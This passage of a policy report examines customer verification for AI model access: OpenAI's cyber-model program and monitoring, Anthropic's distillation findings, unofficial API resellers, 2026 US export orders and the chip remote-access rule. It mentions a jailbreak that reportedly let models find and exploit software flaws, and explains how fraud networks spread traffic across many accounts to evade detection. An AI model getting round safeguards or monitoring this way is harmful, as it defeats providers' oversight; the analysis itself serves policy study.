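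The program also excludes the deployers that are hardest to check. Customers may not put Daybreak into products for their own customers or otherwise pass it on. OpenAI refers companies that want to do this to a separate partner program. A security firm can therefore use Daybreak to test a client's systems with the client's permission, but it can't build a testing agent on Daybreak and sell it to 500 clients. Because only the customer's own staff have access, its promises are easier to keep, but the program offers little experience of checking businesses whose products have thousands of end users.

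OpenAI does vet the customers of one kind of intermediary. A company that wants Daybreak through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, still needs OpenAI's approval. This goes further than banks' checks in correspondent banking. OpenAI can probably do this because only a limited group of customers wants the access. Approving every business that uses its ordinary models through a cloud company would be a much larger job.

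#### Projects and hardware keys

Once approved, a company must still choose where Daybreak is available. For the API, an owner of the company's account must enable it for a particular project, and the company's software may have to request it explicitly. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex coding agent, administrators choose which staff can use it. A company that also serves the public through OpenAI's models can therefore restrict Daybreak to its security team.

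Individual members must protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small device they need to have with them to log in. OpenAI first set a deadline of September 1, 2026 for existing members, then moved it to October 1. A key makes a stolen password much less useful. The customer checks in export control and anti-money-laundering rules have no close equivalent, although banks use similar devices to protect accounts.

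Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that keys cost money to buy and replace, may be unavailable in some countries, and could stop software from calling the models automatically if a person had to use a key each time. The last may be less of a problem than it sounds, because the requirement applies to individual members, and organisations follow a separate process.

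### Monitoring after approval

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company rates GPT-5.6 Cyber "High" and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity under its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and applies extra automated safeguards to API models with either rating. So a model's risk rating affects how OpenAI treats the customers who use it, at least in cybersecurity.

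The safeguards look for signs of suspicious activity. If a customer's traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model while it reviews the activity. OpenAI expects this to affect only a small part of traffic but admits that the safeguards will sometimes flag legitimate security work. Customers who need access restored before a seven-day period ends can contact support.

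A deployer can attach a different identifier to each end user's requests. If one user then behaves suspiciously, OpenAI can suspend that user alone, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, which gives deployers a good reason to distinguish their users. But the identifier only has to be unique, so it is weaker than the data banks pass on under the travel rule.

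OpenAI also gives advice on agents that can take sensitive security actions. The deployer should compare each proposed use of a tool with what it has authorised, pause risky changes for a person's approval, limit which files and networks the agent can reach, and keep logs. The agent should stop if the review system stops working. This advice could have helped PocketOS. OpenAI says its access program approves access to the model but does not set up a customer's tools or environment, so the deployer remains responsible for everything beyond model access.

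Ansari finds that Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, also offers audit logs and has two tiers of abuse monitoring. The standard tier runs for 90 days, and a 60-day tier covers designated models, including some of Anthropic's, in work that could help either attackers or defenders. A deployer that buys Claude through Google may therefore be subject to both Google's monitoring and Anthropic's rules. These findings about monitoring don't establish whose identity Google verifies before they start using the service.

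### Mistakes and appeals

OpenAI's cybersecurity checks have already failed at least once. The company found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and told people to apply again, but did not promise approval. OpenAI did not say in its notice how many people lost access, or whether the fault had let anyone pass who should have failed.

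OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, though some applicants can try again or appeal, depending on the product. Anthropic allows several attempts, then offers a form for contacting its staff, and has a separate appeal process for banned accounts. The 2024 US cloud proposal would have required providers to offer a remedy to honest customers who failed a check, but no such rule applies to model developers.

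A small security firm that fails OpenAI's check can still use the ordinary models, so a mistaken refusal may only slow its work. Wrongly suspending a deployer that has its own customers can do more harm.

Neither company's help pages include a rejection rate, an error rate, the share of appeals that succeed, or the share of API traffic that comes from customers who have passed a check. The last figure would be particularly useful, as its equivalent would have been at TD Bank. Outside researchers could learn something about the checks by applying as customers, as Findley and colleagues did with banks, but they would need to avoid obtaining dangerous capabilities under false pretences.

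### Fraudulent accounts

The best numbers on account fraud come from Anthropic's description of how other developers copied its models. Distillation is training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids customers from distilling Claude without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude:

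| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which would not stand out at a busy software company. A rule that checked only heavy users might therefore have missed many of these accounts. Anthropic had to find the links between them. Egan and Heim had foreseen the same problem for computing power.

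Intermediaries also played a large part. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it, so banning accounts one at a time does little to deter a seller with thousands of them.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and the three developers are its competitors. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. But it says that it has high confidence in the attributions and that industry partners confirmed some of them. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. Even if Anthropic blamed the wrong developer in some cases, it would still have had thousands of accounts whose real users it did not know.

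Anthropic does not say how many of the accounts had passed an identity check, so the figures are stronger evidence that people could open false accounts in large numbers than that passport checks fail. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for the account types that fraudsters had abused most and building better tools for spotting coordinated activity.

The copying continued, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes a chapter on distillation. One distillation case involved Anthropic's most capable class of models, which no other kind of misuse in the report did. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had left distillers with around 90 to 99 percent less data.

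That would be a large improvement, though a 90 percent cut leaves ten times as much as a 99 percent cut. The figure also measures how much distillers could copy, which a developer may be able to reduce without reducing the number of false accounts. A hacker who needs help with one attack does not need millions of answers, so the improvement may do little to keep hackers out.

*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI for tasks such as writing malware. The count includes only accounts Anthropic caught, so it could rise because there are more hackers or because detection has improved.

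OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity and use-case questions will not prevent all misuse, and presents them as an addition to the company's other safeguards. That seems right, because Anthropic found the copying by monitoring how accounts behaved, and would still have needed to do so with a better sign-up form.

### Unofficial resale

Some people who can't or don't want to buy access from a developer get it from an unofficial reseller, who sells the use of an account, usually in breach of the developer's terms. The developer may know the name on the account but not who sends the requests.

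Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured part of this market in *Real Money, Fake Models* by searching the published code of academic papers for these services, which they call "shadow APIs". Of 92 projects from two 2024 AI conferences that used language models through an API, 21 had used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same services. In total, they identified 17 services and 187 papers, and most of the papers had passed peer review.

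Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. A developer that wanted a reseller to check its own customers, as the US cloud proposal would have required, would have trouble finding someone to hold responsible.

Most of the people who wrote the papers worked in places such as China where developers restrict access, and many were probably just trying to do research. The study doesn't measure how many criminals use such services or what share of a developer's traffic passes through them, but it shows that unofficial resale is common enough for ordinary researchers to rely on it in published work.

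The researchers also tested whether customers got the model they paid for. They examined 24 combinations of service and model across three popular services. For one test, called fingerprinting, they gave each model carefully chosen questions and compared its answers with the known answers of other models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the shadow APIs.

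A fingerprint is strong evidence of a substitution but not proof, and the results may not apply to the other 14 services. The shadow services produced slightly fewer harmful answers than the official model on some tests and nearly twice as many on others. This is a problem for any safety system that starts from the model, because a deployer could read the developer's safety documents and build an agent on what it believes is a well-tested model while running something else.

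Criminals use resold access to AI models, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as explaining that attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

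The agency did not say how many attackers used each. Better customer checks could make resold access scarcer and more expensive, but an attacker could then switch to an open-weight model, which requires no account.

### What developers tell one another

Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It also shares intelligence about other misuse with the authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so Anthropic decides whether to share it, whereas banks must file their reports.

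Technical signs of an attack can help another developer recognise it, but they may not identify the customer. Anthropic promises not to share the identity data it collects during verification, except with partners that help it verify people and prevent fraud, or when a valid legal process requires it. This protects honest customers, but it also means that Anthropic cannot simply send other developers the passport details of everyone it has banned.

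The legal protection for American banks that share their suspicions does not cover AI developers, which might also face the antitrust problems that Egan and Heim raised for cloud companies. Developers may still privately warn one another about particular companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its verification rules whether it does this, so it is unclear whether a deployer that one of them bans for fraud could open an account with the other the next day.

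## 2026: export end-use powers reach hosted models and rented computing

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly designed their own customer checks, but in June 2026 the US government used export law to decide who could use two of Anthropic's models. It did this even though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is normally not an export. In November BIS followed with a rule on chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

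### The order to Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. The order created a voluntary way for AI companies to work with the government on releasing their leading models, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a binding "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to export Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, or to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere. The term "foreign person" covers companies formed abroad and anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. It therefore included an engineer from India on a work visa in San Francisco, even one who worked for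 Anthropic.

According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company prompted the letter by telling senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Without those safeguards, the models could reportedly find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

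Anthropic called the decision a misunderstanding. According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), which summarizes the company's statement, Anthropic had reviewed the jailbreak and found that it worked only narrowly. It had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also expose. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to all developers would prevent nearly all new model releases. *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (Padmanabhan, 2026) adds that the company had never relied on a single perfect barrier. It had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or expensive, and monitored use so it could shut down attacks.

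The point about other models is a good objection to this kind of order, because the letter bound only Anthropic. A foreign intelligence service could have switched to a competitor's model if one was equally capable. But Anthropic was describing one jailbreak, and officials also had to consider what a better one might make possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern.

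### Why every customer lost access

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including American citizens, on the day it received the order, because it could not separate out foreign users at short notice. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other Claude models stayed available.

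An IP address can suggest that someone is in Texas, but it can't show whether they are American. Anthropic asked for photo ID only in some cases, and checking the person who opened a company's account would not have revealed the nationalities of the other staff. If a travel company had built a booking agent on Fable 5, Anthropic would also have needed to know the nationality of each customer who used the agent, which the travel company probably didn't know either.

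The 2024 cloud proposal would have been easier to follow because it treated anyone located in the United States as a US person. Banks identify customers when they open accounts, so they can search their records when the government adds a name to a sanctions list. Anthropic received a rule about its users' nationality before it had collected the information needed to apply the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

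In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter made no exemption for Fable 5.

This was much easier to apply than the first letter because Anthropic could check each organisation once and did not have to exclude its foreign staff. It is close to an ordinary export licence, which allows a sale to a named plant without a check on every worker there. On the same day, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on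 a process for later releases.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, 18 days after issuing it. A delay of that length might be a nuisance to a manufacturer waiting to ship a pump, but a deployer's product can stop working as soon as its model becomes unavailable, even if the deployer did nothing to cause the government's concern.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending export law, which had governed transfers of sensitive technology, to the "mere usage" of advanced models.

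Bloomberg made the text of the letter public on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter covered both sending a model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign national. Such a release can count as a "deemed export" even if it happens within an American office. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a release of "technology" or source code.

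A customer who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, without ever seeing the model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a 2016 rule, the bureau wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access does not reveal the underlying technology and so is not a release. The three advisory opinions of 2009 to 2014 also favour Anthropic. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely relied on them and that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

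The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, which Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of using to copy Claude. If a competitor can copy much of what a model can do by training its own model on enough of the answers, then giving that competitor access also gives it some of the technology.

Harvard Law Review answers this with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code, the version it runs. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct something like the source from object code, but the deemed-export rules still exclude object code. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly because someone might, with much effort, copy the model from them.

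Distillation also requires many answers from the model, so a lawyer in Toronto who asks Claude for help with a contract is not meaningfully copying it. The risk of distillation might justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but it is a weak reason to cut off every foreign user.

The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. An employee who works directly with the weights has access to the complete model, which is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review. But Anthropic may have another defence, because the regulations exempt software that its owner has made widely available.

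#### Individual answers as the controlled item

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that the controlled technology may be some of the model's answers rather than the model itself, a theory Harvard Law Review discusses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of the bureau's powers, defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. If Claude explained how to make a controlled missile part, the answer might therefore be technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to the person who asked.

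This theory avoids the argument over release, but it does not fit the June letter. Lutnick named the two models but did not mention particular answers or identify any controlled items that the answers would help someone make. The answers also did not exist when the letter arrived, so banning access to the model would again mean banning potential access.

The theory still has some appeal as a basis for a future rule, because it would stop the missile designer without affecting the lawyer in Toronto. Developers could build on the software they already have for blocking some dangerous answers. But they would have to classify millions of answers a day, whereas an exporter classifies a pump once. An agent might also collect harmless-looking information in separate requests and combine it afterwards.

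#### A rule about military intelligence, applied to everyone

The letter relied partly on a rule that lets the bureau require licences for items at risk of reaching a "military-intelligence end use" or end user. The rule names countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. A Canadian programmer at a legal software company has no obvious connection to military intelligence or to the named countries.

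The government could argue that diversion often starts in a friendly country. Prosecutors say that Super Micro's servers reached China through companies in South-East Asia, and a Chinese intelligence officer could presumably open a Claude account through a front company in Canada. But the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any sensitive export and make the list of countries pointless. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

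Other powers would not obviously have worked better:

| Possible legal basis | What it offers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interim controls on emerging technology, under the Export Control Reform Act (also cited in the June letter) | Covers new technologies essential to national security | Use of a model still has to count as an export |
| The Commerce Control List | One public rule for every developer | The only entry for model weights came from a rule the government had stopped enforcing |
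| A temporary category on the same list | Common technical thresholds, available before a permanent entry | Officials must first work out which technical traits make a model dangerous |
| Emergency economic powers, used for sanctions | Can cover services, including some cloud services to Russia | Congress barred controls on "informational materials", and there is no equivalent of an "is informed" letter |
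| Executive Order 13873, on foreign threats to information technology | Declares an emergency over foreign adversaries | Aimed at imports, and officials must decide which countries or people are adversaries |

The temporary category seems the most promising for future models. Mayer Brown suggests it to give all developers a shared understanding of the government's concerns. Anthropic's competitors could then see whether the same rule applied to them, which they could not do from a confidential letter to Anthropic.

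### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and its complaint described the model as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable's answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some emergency controls. It asked the court to cancel the order and bar the government from enforcing it.

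Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, discusses this in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice dated July 31. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained that an agency had been able to shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She is not neutral, but no one disputes the lack of warning. The lawsuit did not settle whether answering a prompt is an export, so the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

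Legion, which went to court, was a deployer. A government order can also cut off a bank or exporter from a customer or supplier overnight. But a company that has built its whole product around one model may be unable to replace it quickly, particularly if it has tested its agent's instructions and tools only with that model. A deployer can reduce this risk by keeping a second model ready, though it would then have to test its agent with both.

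### The rules on chips before November

While lawyers argued about models, the bureau was also deciding what to do about rented chips. It had inherited a very broad rule from the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Published on January 15, 2025, the rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different treatment for different groups of countries and limits on how many chips some could import. It also added the first control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Customers could still have used those models remotely, because the rule did not cover the models' outputs.

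The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, saying that it "stifled American innovation". Companies then had trouble working out which older requirements still applied, because the rule had rewritten some of them.

Since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, even if the chips are going somewhere else. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company's branch in Germany could not buy the chips without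 a licence.

But the branch could still rent them from a German data centre. The same guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to continue existing services if they otherwise followed the rules.

At the end of June 2026, Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the bureau did not already have this power, which would undermine the June letter to Anthropic. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators sometimes write a law to settle doubt about an existing power.

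The January 2026 conditions for selling H200 chips to China already covered remote access. The Federal Register rule leaves much of the checking to the Chinese buyer, who must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures. The bureau needed a different method for chips in other countries.

### The November rule

The bureau announced the new rule in mid-November, and it took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS's press release (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to introduce its own regulation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department used an "interim final rule" to skip the usual round of public comment. The public can still comment until January 19, 2027, but companies must already comply. By contrast, the cloud identification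 rule began with a 2021 order and still had no final version nearly six years later.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced AI chips if the exporter knows they will go into a foreign data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as based there if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, is there. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The data centre itself can be in any foreign country, and BIS will decide applications case by case.

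Suppose a data centre in Norway wants to buy American chips and rent them to a robotics company in Frankfurt. The robotics company belongs to a holding company in Luxembourg, which belongs to a manufacturer in Shanghai. Although the robotics company and its direct owner are in Europe, their ultimate parent is in China, so the chip seller needs a licence if it knows about the plan and the amount of computing power is large enough.

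This test is simpler than the bureau's suspended affiliates rule, which required exporters to add up the stakes held by listed companies. It also covers far more companies, because the Shanghai manufacturer need not be on any list or have done anything wrong. Anthropic's ban on companies with majority owners in unsupported regions is similarly broad.

The bureau expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. An operator may therefore need to find out about a Chinese minority investor even if the customer's ultimate parent is German. A customer could also hide its real parent behind a nominee, as happened with the North Korean arms shipment, where the nominee was a cook in Auckland. But the operator has a better chance of noticing than most exporters,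 because a customer that rents hundreds of AI chips usually negotiates a contract and pays large bills every month.

#### What the customer runs

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to decide what to show people. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent many chips abroad to recommend products to its customers. The bureau says such systems do not pose the same national security threat.

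Under the exception, the customer's purpose matters as well as its ownership, and purpose is harder to check. The retailer could use the same chips to recommend shoes during the day and train a language model at night. The operator would struggle to tell these uses apart without reading the customer's data, a problem Egan and Heim foresaw.

### How many chips reach the threshold

The licence duty begins when the data centre provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to the companies concerned. The same measure has been part of American chip controls since 2023. For one chip, the calculation is:

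*total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length*

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. A chip can usually do more calculations per second with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts different kinds of calculation on a similar scale. The rules use the highest result the chip can reach, and they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations.

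Nvidia's H200, the chip in the January rule on sales to China, can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second with eight-bit numbers. Its total processing performance is therefore:

*1,979 × 8 = 15,832*

Dividing the threshold by this figure gives:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96*

So it takes 758 H200s to exceed the threshold, or about 95 servers at eight chips each. It would take fewer chips if each were faster.

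The threshold depends on the maximum combined speed of a customer's chips, whereas Egan and Heim's depended on the total number of calculations the customer did. A speed threshold is easier to apply because the operator knows which chips are in the contract before the customer starts using them, but a customer with fewer chips can still do a lot of computing by running them for longer. At full speed, 757 H200s would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, using 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of full speed, which is more realistic, they would take just over a year.

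#### Linked data centres

A customer cannot avoid the rule by splitting its chips between connected sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up the computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they function as a whole. If a Chinese company rented 400 H200s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo from an operator that linked the two sites in this way, the total would be about 12.7 million, and the exporter would need a licence.

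But if the Chinese company rented from two unrelated operators with separate facilities, each would apparently stay below the threshold, and neither would necessarily know about the other. The rule would not catch the customer unless the operators shared information, as Egan and Heim had proposed. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how sites are added up to be important subjects for public comment. It also suggests operators consider keeping the computing power for these customers separate.

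### When a data centre changes its customers

In the Norwegian example, the chip seller knew about the Frankfurt company before the sale. If the data centre had signed that contract a year later, the seller might have done nothing wrong, because export law usually judges exporters by what they knew at the time.

The November rule also requires the owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, to get a licence before starting to provide a significant amount of computing power to such a customer. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The operator also can't avoid the duty by putting American chips inside a foreign-made server. Some other controls don't cover foreign products with a small enough share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this allowance does not apply here.

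Legally, the chip is still the controlled item. Export law has long covered changes of use or user within a foreign country, known as in-country transfers. The rule applies this idea to a new rental contract, even though the chip stays in the same rack, so the bureau can control a service without declaring the service itself an export.

The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows but does not completely overturn the bureau's earlier position on cloud computing. One probable gap is inside the United States. A chip sent from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is not exported, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent it there without a licence. Egan and Heim also preferred to keep such customers on American clouds, but only with customer checks. The government proposed these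 checks in 2024 but has not made them compulsory.

Requiring approval for later changes would be valuable for AI agents. A deployer with approval for an agent that answers customers' questions might need fresh approval before letting it issue refunds. OpenAI's cybersecurity customers already have to report material changes to their answers, but a data centre covered by the November rule must have its licence before the new service begins.

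Data centres rarely sign contracts for hundreds of chips, though, while a deployer can connect a new tool in minutes and may do so every week. A developer could not send each change to a government office that took 62 days on average to process a licence in 2025. The developer would have to limit prior approval to a few powerful tools or automate most of the decisions.

#### Ninety days for existing services

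Many data centres were already serving Chinese companies when the rule appeared. They must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, or "face future export restrictions". At the bureau's average speed in 2025, an operator would have to apply by about December 17 to get an answer in time. The bureau may be slower if many operators apply at once.

The penalty is a threat to future supplies. That may be enough to secure compliance, because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will gradually lose customers to one that can. American authorities have similar power over foreign banks, which fear losing their dollar accounts.

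It is less clear that these operators did anything wrong in the past. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". The bureau's 2009 opinion and its May 2026 guidance had both given operators reason to think their services were allowed.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

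For these countries, officials can examine a buyer before the chips leave, which matters most in South-East Asia, where the bureau has had very few inspectors. However, the licence duty does not add inspectors, and honest buyers in Jakarta will have to wait as well as shell companies. The bureau can extend the duty to other countries. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

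A separate part of the rule makes it harder for chip factories to rebut the presumption that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres. In the same document, the bureau formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. This removed an existing entry for models from the Commerce Control List five months after the government had tried to control two models by letter.

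### Hosted models under the November rule

The June order and the November rule both cover services that customers use remotely, but they require suppliers to have very different information. Anthropic needed to know the nationality of every person who might send a prompt, while a data-centre operator needs to know who ultimately owns a small number of large customers. Ownership can be hard to trace, but an employee can research it before the operator signs a contract. To avoid another complete shutdown, a developer could also find out in advance who owns each deployer and which countries it serves, without asking for every end user's passport.

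The two measures may also overlap. The November rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power used to train or run models. A Chinese company might use a hosted model so heavily that its requests occupied more than 757 H200s in a Norwegian data centre. The company would have rented no chips, but the operator would be using its own chips on the company's behalf. If the bureau counts this as indirect access, the operator would need a licence. It would have to ask the model's developer which customers were sending the requests, and the developer might know only the name of a reseller.

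## One AI agent taken through all three systems

Suppose a firm called Tidewell looks after computers for businesses too small to have their own IT staff. It has twelve staff in Oregon and two American founders, who each own half. It buys access to a model from a cloud company that resells it for the developer. Tidewell adds instructions, tools and passwords, and sells the resulting agent to 400 businesses, including a dental practice and a recruitment agency. The agent installs updates, resets passwords and makes backups.

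Tidewell is fictional, and none of the three systems currently requires anyone to ask it about its agent. But the questions that banks, exporters and cloud providers would ask a customer are well documented, so we can work out roughly what the reseller would learn if it had to ask the same questions.

### At sign-up

| What the reseller might learn | Bank-style check | Export-style check | 2024 cloud rule |
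|---|---|---|---|
| Tidewell's name and address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its owners | Yes, from 25 percent | Only if something looks wrong | Yes, from 25 percent |
| What the agent is for | In general terms | In a signed statement | No |
| Who the clients are | No | Those Tidewell can already name | No |
| What the agent can do on a client's computers | No set question | Only if the statement covers it | No |

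Under bank rules, the reseller would also estimate Tidewell's normal activity. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the agency's guidance for banks, gives the typical number of deposits in a month as an example. Tidewell's normal activity might be two million requests a month, mostly at night when clients' offices are closed. The reseller could then stop asking for information, because a bank may decide it needs no more from a customer it judges to be low-risk.

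An exporter would want to know who will use the product. Tidewell could hardly say, since it is signing up to build something it has not yet sold. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the export bureau's advice on knowing one's customer, describes a similar case as a red flag, in which a distributor has no factory but orders chip-making equipment that suppliers normally customise for the user. The exporter must then identify the real user before going ahead. Tidewell's reseller could ask the same question, but the answer would change every time Tidewell won or lost a client.

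An exporter has no general duty to verify what a customer tells it unless there is a red flag, so Tidewell's statement that the agent administers small businesses' computers would probably be accepted.

The 2024 cloud rule probably would not have covered access to a hosted model, so its column assumes an extended version that does. An American reseller would then have to run its own identification program, though the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed letting resellers adopt the original provider's by agreement. Once the reseller established that Tidewell and both its founders were American, the rule would stop applying to the account. If a Canadian in Toronto later bought a quarter of the firm, the reseller would have to verify the new owner's identity, even though the agent would pose the same risk as before.

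i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposed definition of a provider ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information. The objection has some force here. Tidewell knows its 400 clients, the reseller knows Tidewell, and the developer may know only the reseller.

### A client steals a competitor's files

In its second month as a client, the recruitment agency gives the agent a login stolen from a competitor and tells it to back up the competitor's list of job candidates. The agent makes backups all day, so the request looks ordinary.

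A reseller that monitored Tidewell as a bank monitors an account would probably miss this. If all 400 clients use the agent equally, each accounts for 0.25 percent of the traffic, so the agency could use it ten times as much as before and raise Tidewell's total by only a little over 2 percent. The reseller would be more likely to notice if Tidewell attached a separate identifier to each client's requests, as OpenAI's customers can do for their end users. The reseller could then compare the agency's usage with its past usage and with that of the other 399 clients.

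Under export rules, Tidewell might have to act if the thief were careless. Suppose the agency emails Tidewell's help desk to ask why the agent can't open the competitor's payroll folder. According to BIS, an employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so Tidewell could not simply close the support ticket and carry on.

Records kept under the cloud rule would help afterwards, but they would lead investigators to Tidewell, which holds the account, rather than to the agency. The competitor would have trouble identifying even Tidewell. *Who Owns This Agent?* explains that the victim of an agent sees the login and the copied files, while the model's supplier sees the requests and the account behind them, so neither can match the two alone.

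### Tidewell lets the agent delete things

Clients complain about full disks, so Tidewell gives the agent permission to delete files and whole storage volumes. Tidewell can grant this permission in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone monitoring the agent.

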